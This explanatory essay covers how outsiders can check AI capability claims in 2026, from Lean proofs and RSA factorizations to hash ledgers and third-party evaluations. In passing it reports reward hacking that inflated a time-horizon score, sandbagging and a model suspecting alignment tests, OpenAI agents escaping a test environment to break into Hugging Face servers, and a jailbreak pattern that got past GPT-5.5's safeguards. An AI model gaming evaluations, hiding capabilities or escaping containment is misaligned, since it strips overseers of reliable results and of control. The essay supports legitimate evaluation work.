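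Outsiders therefore knew at once that the factors were right, however Lu had found them, but they knew almost nothing about the method. A day later Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported that Lu had offered few details beyond a claim, perhaps a joke, to have used pencil and paper. Lu seemed not to have used AI, although the account of Cognition's AI, Devin, had suggested otherwise. Hall guessed that Lu had tried primes at random, which can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length. Later that month a thread on Hacker News discussed a fuller account, in which a swarm of AI agents helped and the computing took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is the kind of chip that also runs AI models).

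Sixteen days after Lu's post, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number, the two factors, the date and the statement that he did it "with Claude", but not the method or the cost. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) adds that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but this doesn't confirm how long the job took, how much computing it used or what Claude contributed. "With Claude" could mean that the model rewrote the whole program or fixed a single bug.

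These numbers make a good test because somebody else chose them. If Marram picked its own 300-digit number and announced the factors, it would have shown nothing, since it could have made the number by multiplying two primes. Cook estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the minimum that experts now recommend, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260, so a correct factorization of RSA-260 would not mean that AI has broken RSA.

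### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can make a proof nearly as easy to check as a multiplication by writing it in a language that a computer can follow. Lean is currently the most popular such language. In *Lean*, the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives a small example. Lean can define a number n as odd if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies k = 1. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, calculates 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3 and accepts the proof. If the user supplies k = 2, the kernel gets 5 and rejects it. A proof of a famous theorem has far more steps, but the kernel checks each one just as mechanically. Readers only need to trust the kernel to accept a proof, even if the program that wrote it is unreliable.

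The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement matches the claim in the press release. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A hasty translation into Lean uses "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

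A slip that makes the formal statement false is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement if Lean's kernel works. A slip that makes the theorem easier than the real one is much worse, because a proof of the easy version will pass. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents six small, deliberately misleading files. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is a prime number, and Lean reports a successful build for all six. Two of them rely on an unproved assumption, which shows up when someone asks Lean to list what the proof depends on. One bypasses the kernel, and fails when someone replays the proof through it. The other three change what the symbols mean, so they pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice.

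The amount a reader must check to know what a proof establishes varies enormously. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proves that a certain kind of fast factoring method exists. The proof is about 35,000 lines long, but a reader has to check only 13 lines to know what it proves. By contrast, the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

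Some proofs are also too big for an ordinary computer to check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had produced. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Only people with a very large computer can check a proof like this, and everyone else has to rely on their word. Their word is much safer to rely on than a developer's, because they need not know one another and any of them could expose a false report.

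Kernels can have bugs too. Lean had one this summer that affected its soundness, the guarantee that only valid proofs pass. People can guard against this by exporting a proof and running it through checkers that other programmers wrote. A false proof would then have to exploit a fault in every checker.

### Proofs from models that nobody outside can use

By the start of August 2026, OpenAI had published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. No one had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least ten years. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, which anyone can download and verify in minutes, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026).

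OpenAI also said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried only these ten, it spent at most $20,000. If it spent $2,000 on each of 500 problems, it spent $1 million, or $100,000 per success. The ten proofs would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. The dollar figure is also based on the token prices of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is weak evidence of what the unreleased model costs to run.

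In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, fewer than half of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it counts only the errors that somebody has found. Buzzard also counted around 38 papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI described the files only as code that goes with the papers, but a reader who sees "722 papers, many with Lean proofs" may assume that Lean has checked the main theorems. For that paper, a reporter can state the corollary as fact but should attribute the claim to have proved the conjecture to OpenAI.

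Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly others can confirm a claim without relying on the person who made it. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code but no written paper, because the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. That day, a newspaper reader had only the word of one employee of a company whose shares had started trading the day before. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day more than 175,000 modules of the code had passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.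 News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) adds that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, had declared full confidence in the proof. None of these people needed access to the model or an understanding of the argument. It probably helped that the hypothesis is short to state and that Mathlib already contained a statement of it.

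OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory took longer to settle because the hard part was checking the theorem's statement. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's theorem is that it exists as a mathematically sound object in four dimensions. (The Millennium Prize problem also requires a separate proof of a "mass gap".) OpenAI took the result to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November the committee was comparing the definitions in the Lean files with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November it reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the object it had built was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger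 tests and accepted the submission after it passed them.

The kernel would have accepted both the weak theorem and the strong one, so the public would have learned of the difference only from people who knew the physics. The same experts found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Proof checkers can't detect that either, because a proof can be valid even if the announcement doesn't credit the source of its central idea.

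Critics objected that the committee was holding back OpenAI's material while reviewing it. The committee defended a short delay because it could then release the material with an explanation of what the proof does and doesn't establish, but it suspended the practice until physicists have discussed the policy openly. It published everything else it held and marked each item as unassessed. That label is worth keeping in any report about those files.

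### How much of it did the model do?

A proof can pass Lean's check whether a person, a model or a team of both wrote it. Even when the result is beyond doubt, readers therefore have only the developer's word for who did which part of the work. Jacobs, in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, reports that OpenAI's unreleased model reached its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in 88 hours with as many as 10,000 agents. Anthropic says that Claude produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, "working largely autonomously". Readers can't check how long either model took or how autonomously Claude worked.

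The result can still be evidence about the model, depending on how likely anyone would have been to get it without one. The Riemann proof is strong evidence. A mathematician who wrote ten pages a day would need 68 years to fill 250,000 pages, so software must have written nearly all of it. Mathematicians had also failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years, so a secret team of human helpers is a poor explanation. But Alpöge is a number theorist, and his phrase was "working with Claude". He may have supplied an idea that everything else depends on, or mostly watched. It is therefore safe to say that Claude wrote most of the proof, but not that it proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own.

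We can learn much less about any model from the factorisations. A team factored RSA-250 in 2020 with known methods and thousands of computers. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing and was "certainly feasible". A determined engineer with enough spare chips might well have factored it without AI. The Yang–Mills proof falls somewhere in between, because people had already done part of it but nobody had finished it.

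Failures are the hardest thing for outsiders to count, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing one. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a known bound on a related question. Unlike most announcements, the page also names the two company mathematicians who examined the work and the colleague who helped with the Lean version. Outsiders therefore know of at least one failure before the success in November, but not how many others there were.

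The same result might honestly be described as very expensive or almost free, depending on how its cost is counted. According to the account of the RSA-260 factorisation on Hacker News, the computing was worth about $400,000 at market prices, or roughly $3.40 per GPU-hour, but had no marginal cost because the chips would otherwise have been idle. One commenter objected that modern chips use far more power when busy than when idle.

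A developer could support its account by publishing the complete logs, including the prompts and abandoned attempts, but readers would have to trust that the logs were complete. If the developer releases the model, outsiders can run a better test by giving it a different open problem of similar difficulty and counting the attempts. They shouldn't ask it for the same proof, because its training data may by then include the published one.

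### Sealing a claim now and opening it later

Marram can keep the details of Tern's flaw secret and still prove later that it knew about the flaw today, if it publishes a cryptographic commitment now. The commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a code of fixed length. One widely used function, SHA-3-512, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different code.

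1. Marram writes a full description of the flaw, m, and generates a long string of random characters, r.
2. It joins the two and computes the hash, c = H(r, m).
3. It publishes c and keeps r and m secret.
4. After the maker has fixed the flaw, Marram publishes r and m. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with c.

A commitment scheme is *binding* if the person who made a commitment can't later open it as a different text. To cheat, Marram would have to find two texts with the same hash, and for SHA-3-512 the best general method needs about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A scheme is *hiding* if the published code reveals nothing useful about the text. Cryptographers test this with a game in which an observer picks two texts, sees a commitment to one of them, and guesses which one. The scheme passes if no feasible amount of computing lets the observer do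 noticeably better than chance.

The random characters keep the text hidden. Suppose Marram hashed only a short sentence naming one of 10,000 controllers and one of 100 types of flaw. There are a million such sentences, and an attacker with a laptop could hash them all within seconds and see which one matched. If r contains 256 random bits, the attacker would have to guess those as well. Anyone who publishes a hash without random characters is therefore relying on the text being too detailed to guess.

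Anthropic (2026) runs a public ledger of this kind for flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries, each a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the program's maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the finding's status and severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes, and readers can then check the published details against the hash.

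The "date committed" should be treated with caution, because Anthropic states that it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. If an entry dated 1 June first appears on the page on 1 September, and the maintainers publicly fixed the flaw on 1 August, anybody could have written the description in August by reading the fix. The hash shows only that the text existed by 1 September, and only if somebody other than the company kept a copy of the page. That copy should include the full hashes, because the summary table prints just the first twelve characters, and someone trying to cheat could find two texts that match on those in about 17 million attempts.

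A hash also can't show who or what wrote the text. If an Anthropic engineer found a flaw by hand and entered it in the ledger, the entry would look exactly like one from Claude. The ledger covers several Claude models, so it can't by itself support a claim about Mythos Preview. A matching hash doesn't prove that the description is true, either. The maintainers, or anyone else who can run the program, still have to confirm that the flaw exists.

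Binding also applies to each commitment separately, so a tipster can seal a hundred contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true. To guard against this, readers have to count every entry, including the unopened ones. Anthropic helps by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger with their hash and date, marking them as withdrawn, and striking them through if it withdrew them before revealing the finding. Suppose Marram published 1,000 commitments, opened 50 that all turned out to be real flaws, withdrew 200 and left 750 sealed. It could truthfully advertise that every flaw it had revealed was real, but readers would know only that at least 5% of its entries were. Some of the 750 might be waiting for a fix, so readers also need to know the date by which Marram has promised to open them.

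## What outside testing adds and what limits it

A published hash can show that Marram had described a flaw by a certain date, but not how often Tern finds flaws or what it cannot do. Learning that requires running the model many times under known conditions. Only people with access from the developer can do this with an unreleased model, so an outside test usually depends on the cooperation of the company whose claims are in question.

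A few organisations do most outside testing. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete and studies whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests them for the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had more. Developers sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, which makes it hard to ask the testers what they did.

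Suppose Marram invites Sedge, a small nonprofit, to test whether Tern can write a working attack on a pump controller. Marram could influence the result at every stage, and Sedge could also get it wrong through its own mistakes.

### Choosing the tasks

A test is valid for a claim if its results are good evidence for that claim, so the same test can be valid for one claim but not another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces the check to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which it can't. The guide's main example of a mismatch is the common use of GPQA, a respected science benchmark, as evidence of a general ability to reason.

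If Sedge plants 50 flaws in old pump programs and Tern finds 30, Sedge has measured a criterion and can predict that Tern will find about 60% of other flaws planted in the same way. But as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, real tasks don't come from a standard test set. Real flaws might be subtler than planted ones, or Tern might do much better in the field, where an attacker can choose the weakest target. Finding 30 planted flaws is very little evidence that "Tern understands industrial control systems", which is a claim about a construct.

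Marram knows where Tern is weak, so it shouldn't choose the tasks alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. Sedge also has to keep its tasks secret, because if it runs them on Marram's servers, Marram may see them and could train the next version of Tern on them. Secure computing environments can hide the tests from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

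### Which model, how much access and how long

A developer usually has more than one version of a model. Marram might have several copies saved during training, an internal research version with extra tools, and a version with filters that it plans to sell. Testing the filtered version shows what a customer could do with Tern on release day, but not what someone who stole the weights could do. To test the latter, Sedge needs a "helpful-only" version, which Marram has not trained to refuse requests. Marram may also keep training Tern after handing it over, so the model Sedge tested in March may not be the one Marram announces in April. Sedge should therefore report which version it tested, and readers shouldn't assume the result applies to the others.

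Marram must also decide how deeply Sedge may look inside the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as the standing instructions the model runs under and a list of its safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
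| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity, and can train the model further on their own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can examine and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive, such as the developer's full internal test reports | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

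Deeper access can reveal things that prompting misses. Suppose Tern gives a dangerous one-word answer with a probability of 0.2%. A tester who asks 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, while a tester who can see the word probabilities can read the 0.2% directly. Companies have reason to hesitate to give this access, because someone with those probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, monitored connections and similar measures from other industries could probably handle the risk.

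Official rules are vague about how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", according to Charnock and colleagues. It doesn't list what would be sufficient for each test, so Sedge and Marram could both cite it to support opposing positions. It still sets a useful minimum. If Marram offered only a chat window with filters that Sedge could not switch off, Sedge could point out that this doesn't let anyone measure what the unfiltered model can do.

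The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. With three weeks or less, testers can usually run the tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones, build tools for the model or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. A short test is therefore much better at finding an ability than at showing that the model lacks it.

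### How the setup changes the score

Testers also have to choose the harness around the model and a compute budget for each task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) bases these choices on the claim the testers want to make.

- **What a model can do.** Testers should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
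- **Which model is better.** They should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and give every model the same harness or the same small set of harnesses.
- **Whether the safeguards hold.** They should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

In OpenAI's own simulated cyberattacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness preserved relevant details as the task grew longer. Suppose that Tern finds every planted flaw in a harness that Marram built for it. In a standard harness, Tern finds only 70% of them and its rival Plover finds 80%. Both of Tern's scores are correct. The first supports the claim that Tern can find all the flaws when the setup suits it, but not the claim that Tern is better than Plover, because comparing Tern's 100% with Plover's 80% compares setups as well as models.

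Results also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When the UK institute raised the budget in a test of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, results improved by up to 59% and were still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI rightly concludes that testers should describe such a score as performance at that budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

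OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing companies' models. This advice is most credible for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a better harness makes OpenAI's model look more alarming. It is less credible for comparisons with rivals, because Codex may suit OpenAI's models best.

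### Grading the answers

Automatic scoring can credit a model with work it didn't do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can be expected to complete at a given reliability. The initial scoring gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of the successes the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, which testers call reward hacking. When those runs no longer counted as successes, the estimate from the same outputs fell to about 6 hours.

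Scores can also understate a model's ability. The model may lack a file it needs, or the scoring may require a detail that wasn't in the instructions. The model may also refuse a task it could have done. If Tern refuses 40 of Sedge's 100 tasks and fails the other 60, "Tern failed all 100" is true but misleading, because Sedge has learned about Tern's ability from only 60 of them. OpenAI asks testers to report how many samples were affected by refusals, and to check every evaluation run for reward hacking, faulty tasks and leaked answers.

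Sedge should therefore grade the work, or at least read a good sample of the transcripts. If Marram runs the tasks and sends Sedge a spreadsheet of passes and fails, Sedge's report adds very little evidence beyond Marram's own claim.

### What a run of failures can rule out

A single verified success proves that a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Failures can only limit how often it succeeds. If Tern has probability p of writing a working attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

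(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 30 attempts with no successes, Sedge can rule out success rates above about 10%. To rule out a rate of 1% it needs 299 failures, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. Ruling out one success in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures. If Tern succeeds once, Sedge needs 473 attempts to rule out 1%.

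To "rule out" a rate above 1% here means only that so many failures in a row would be unlikely if the rate were that high. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how likely that seemed before the test, so it needn't be 95%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply this kind of test to published evaluations and find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities are statistically too weak for the safety thresholds their policy claims imply. They also report that testers who check the evidence as they go, and stop once it is strong enough, need up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

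Testing many abilities at once makes mistakes more likely. Suppose Sedge tries ten kinds of attack, 299 times each, and Tern's true success rate is 1% for each kind. Sedge has about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, which raises the requirement to 528 failures for each.

The threshold should depend on who might use the model. A 1% success rate is of little use to a hobbyist who makes five attempts, but at $20 an attempt, a patient criminal would pay $2,000 on average for each success. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success.

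All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which often isn't true. If Sedge runs Tern ten times against each of 30 controllers and every attempt fails, it has 300 failures, but Tern may fail on a given controller for the same reason every time. In the extreme case, Sedge has only 30 independent results and can rule out only success rates above about 10%. The 30 controllers also have to be a fair sample of the ones that matter.

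Weak elicitation is a worse problem, because more trials don't help. The bound applies only to Tern as Sedge ran it. If Sedge's harness loses Tern's notes halfway through every long task, Tern might fail 3,000 times and then succeed once somebody fixes the harness. Tests of safeguards have the same problem. The UK institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's protections on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically. Someone who typed in the same requests without the attack could have honestly reported a long run of refusals.

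A model may also recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose that Tern recognises 90% of Sedge's tests and deliberately fails those. A true success rate of 10% would then appear as 1%, so 299 failures would rule out only true rates above 10%. If Tern recognised every test, no number of failures would be evidence of what it could do.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are reassuring, although a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well. Apollo could not have detected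 this suspicion from the final answers alone. It could also read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI has let Apollo and METR do since GPT-5.

### Who may publish

Marram's last chance to influence the result comes after the test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All twelve scored 0% on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company that has made no such commitment may still leave its evaluators alone, and Anthropic has replaced its policy since the study. But under the policies studied, an evaluator who wants to publish bad news has only whatever protection its own contract provides.

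METR has described its terms with developers in unusual detail. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of private information. None of the four had a right to approve the public report, though some of METR's earlier agreements had required such approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

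Each company could still remove private information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company missing from the four refused to take part, withdrew or was never invited. METR also says that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

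These admissions are credible because they make METR look less independent. They also help readers weigh the report, since all these pressures favoured the companies. METR reached the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, and this deserves more weight because METR reached it despite the pressures. Its conclusion that the agents could not have made such deployments very hard to shut down deserves a little less weight, because it was reassuring and the pressures favoured it.

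Money can also compromise a tester. METR says it is funded by donations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard frauds as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few big clients. An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose access to a developer's models, which would harm its work because there are only a handful of frontier developers to test.

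### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on the developer's staff to answer their questions. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

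*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a letter about their dismissals and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press account carried by ABC News, reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three called the stated reasons pretexts and believed OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out on safety or working with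 outside researchers.

OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also denied abandoning its safety commitments. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared, with whom, or which rule this broke.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR can still send it something the agreement doesn't cover, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in the rule because companies will not give testers deep access if confidential material is shared informally. The researchers also have reputations to defend, and OpenAI has regulators to worry about. An outsider can state that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that the two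 sides disagree about why, but can't responsibly assert either motive as fact.

Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who isn't sure what the three did wrong may give the next evaluator shorter answers. The company could reduce that risk by publishing the rule and naming a person who decides in advance what staff may share. Charnock and colleagues recommend such a liaison, although mainly to save staff time.

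### How much an audit can assure

Testing one model provides little evidence about the rest of the company, even when the developer cooperates fully. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a developer's safety and security claims can provide.

| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
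| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with prompts to several versions of one system and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to elicit, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with a partial view of the models' internals, samples of logs and interviews with staff | Carelessness, and favourable results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
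| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

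At AAL-1, the lowest audit level, auditors may catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch lies, because they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Someone who cites an AAL-1 audit of Marram is therefore relying partly on Marram's word. METR's spring pilot covered whole companies, as a higher-level audit would, but its assessment window lasted only four weeks.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo, so they would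 benefit from more demand for audits. They are also unusually frank about how little an AAL-1 audit can show.

The paper includes a sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit that used API access for three weeks: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That conclusion could be true even if Tern assisted with familiar attacks, occasionally assisted with new ones, or would do so after a fourth week of effort. If Marram's press release restated it as "independent experts confirm that Tern cannot be used for cyberattacks", it would attribute to Sedge a finding that Sedge did not make.

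## The Mythos Preview claims, April to November 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these ideas because almost every kind of evidence about it appeared within seven months. Anthropic made a very large claim about a model that hardly anyone outside the company could run. Critics, government testers, a rival company and the maintainers of the affected programs then responded, and Anthropic published counts of its own. The conclusions that the evidence supported changed several times during those months.

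### 7 April: "thousands" of flaws and 198 reviews

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", and that all the major operating systems and browsers had some. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and its severity, from low to critical, rates the harm this could do. Anthropic said that the software's developers had not known about these flaws. It gave only about fifty organisations access to the model, so that they could start fixing their software.

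Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They described a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that its maintainers had already fixed. More than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unfixed, so they withheld the details and published hash commitments for some of them. They also usefully reported the scale of the whole OpenBSD search, which took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the team warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

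The claim of "thousands" was an extrapolation from 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these rates held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

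A sample of 198 is large enough to be informative. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 198, p is 176/198 (176 is the whole number of agreements closest to 89% of 198), and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 84% to 93%.

But the interval is for agreement about severity, not for the share of reports that described real flaws. If the contractors threw out every imaginary flaw before rating the rest, 89% agreement would be compatible with any number of false alarms. If they counted each imaginary flaw as a disagreement of more than one level, at most about 2% of the 198 reports were false alarms, which would be excellent. Carlini and colleagues don't say which method the contractors used.

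The formula also assumes that every report had the same chance of being in the sample, but Anthropic sent its highest-severity findings to the reviewers first. Suppose there were 5,000 reports, and reviewers would agree with 89% of the 1,000 that Claude rated most serious but with only half of the others. The agreement rate for all 5,000 would be about 58%, but a sample from the top 1,000 would give about 89%, however large it was.

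Some separate evidence indicated that the flaws were real. Most of the flaws the team described involved programs misusing memory, which an automatic tool can detect almost without error. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 flaws in Firefox that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all of them proved genuine. The team admitted that it had no equally good check for logic errors, where a program breaks its own rules without misusing memory.

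A reporter writing that evening could have stated as fact that maintainers had fixed several old flaws, at least one of which let an attacker crash machines remotely. The reporter would have needed to attribute to Anthropic the claims that Mythos Preview had found these flaws, that it had done so almost without human help, and that there were thousands more. It would have been false to write that experts had confirmed 89% of the flaws.

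### April: critics, small models and a government test

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that withholding the model stopped other experts from validating the claims (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*). In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on 17 April, Schneier and Lie (2026) called the published examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code.

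The missing false-alarm rate affects how much work it takes to confirm each real flaw. Suppose a model finds 2,000 real flaws and an expert needs two hours to check each report. With 200 false alarms, checking takes 2.2 hours per real flaw. With 20,000 false alarms, it takes 22 hours. The developer could announce "thousands of flaws" in either case.

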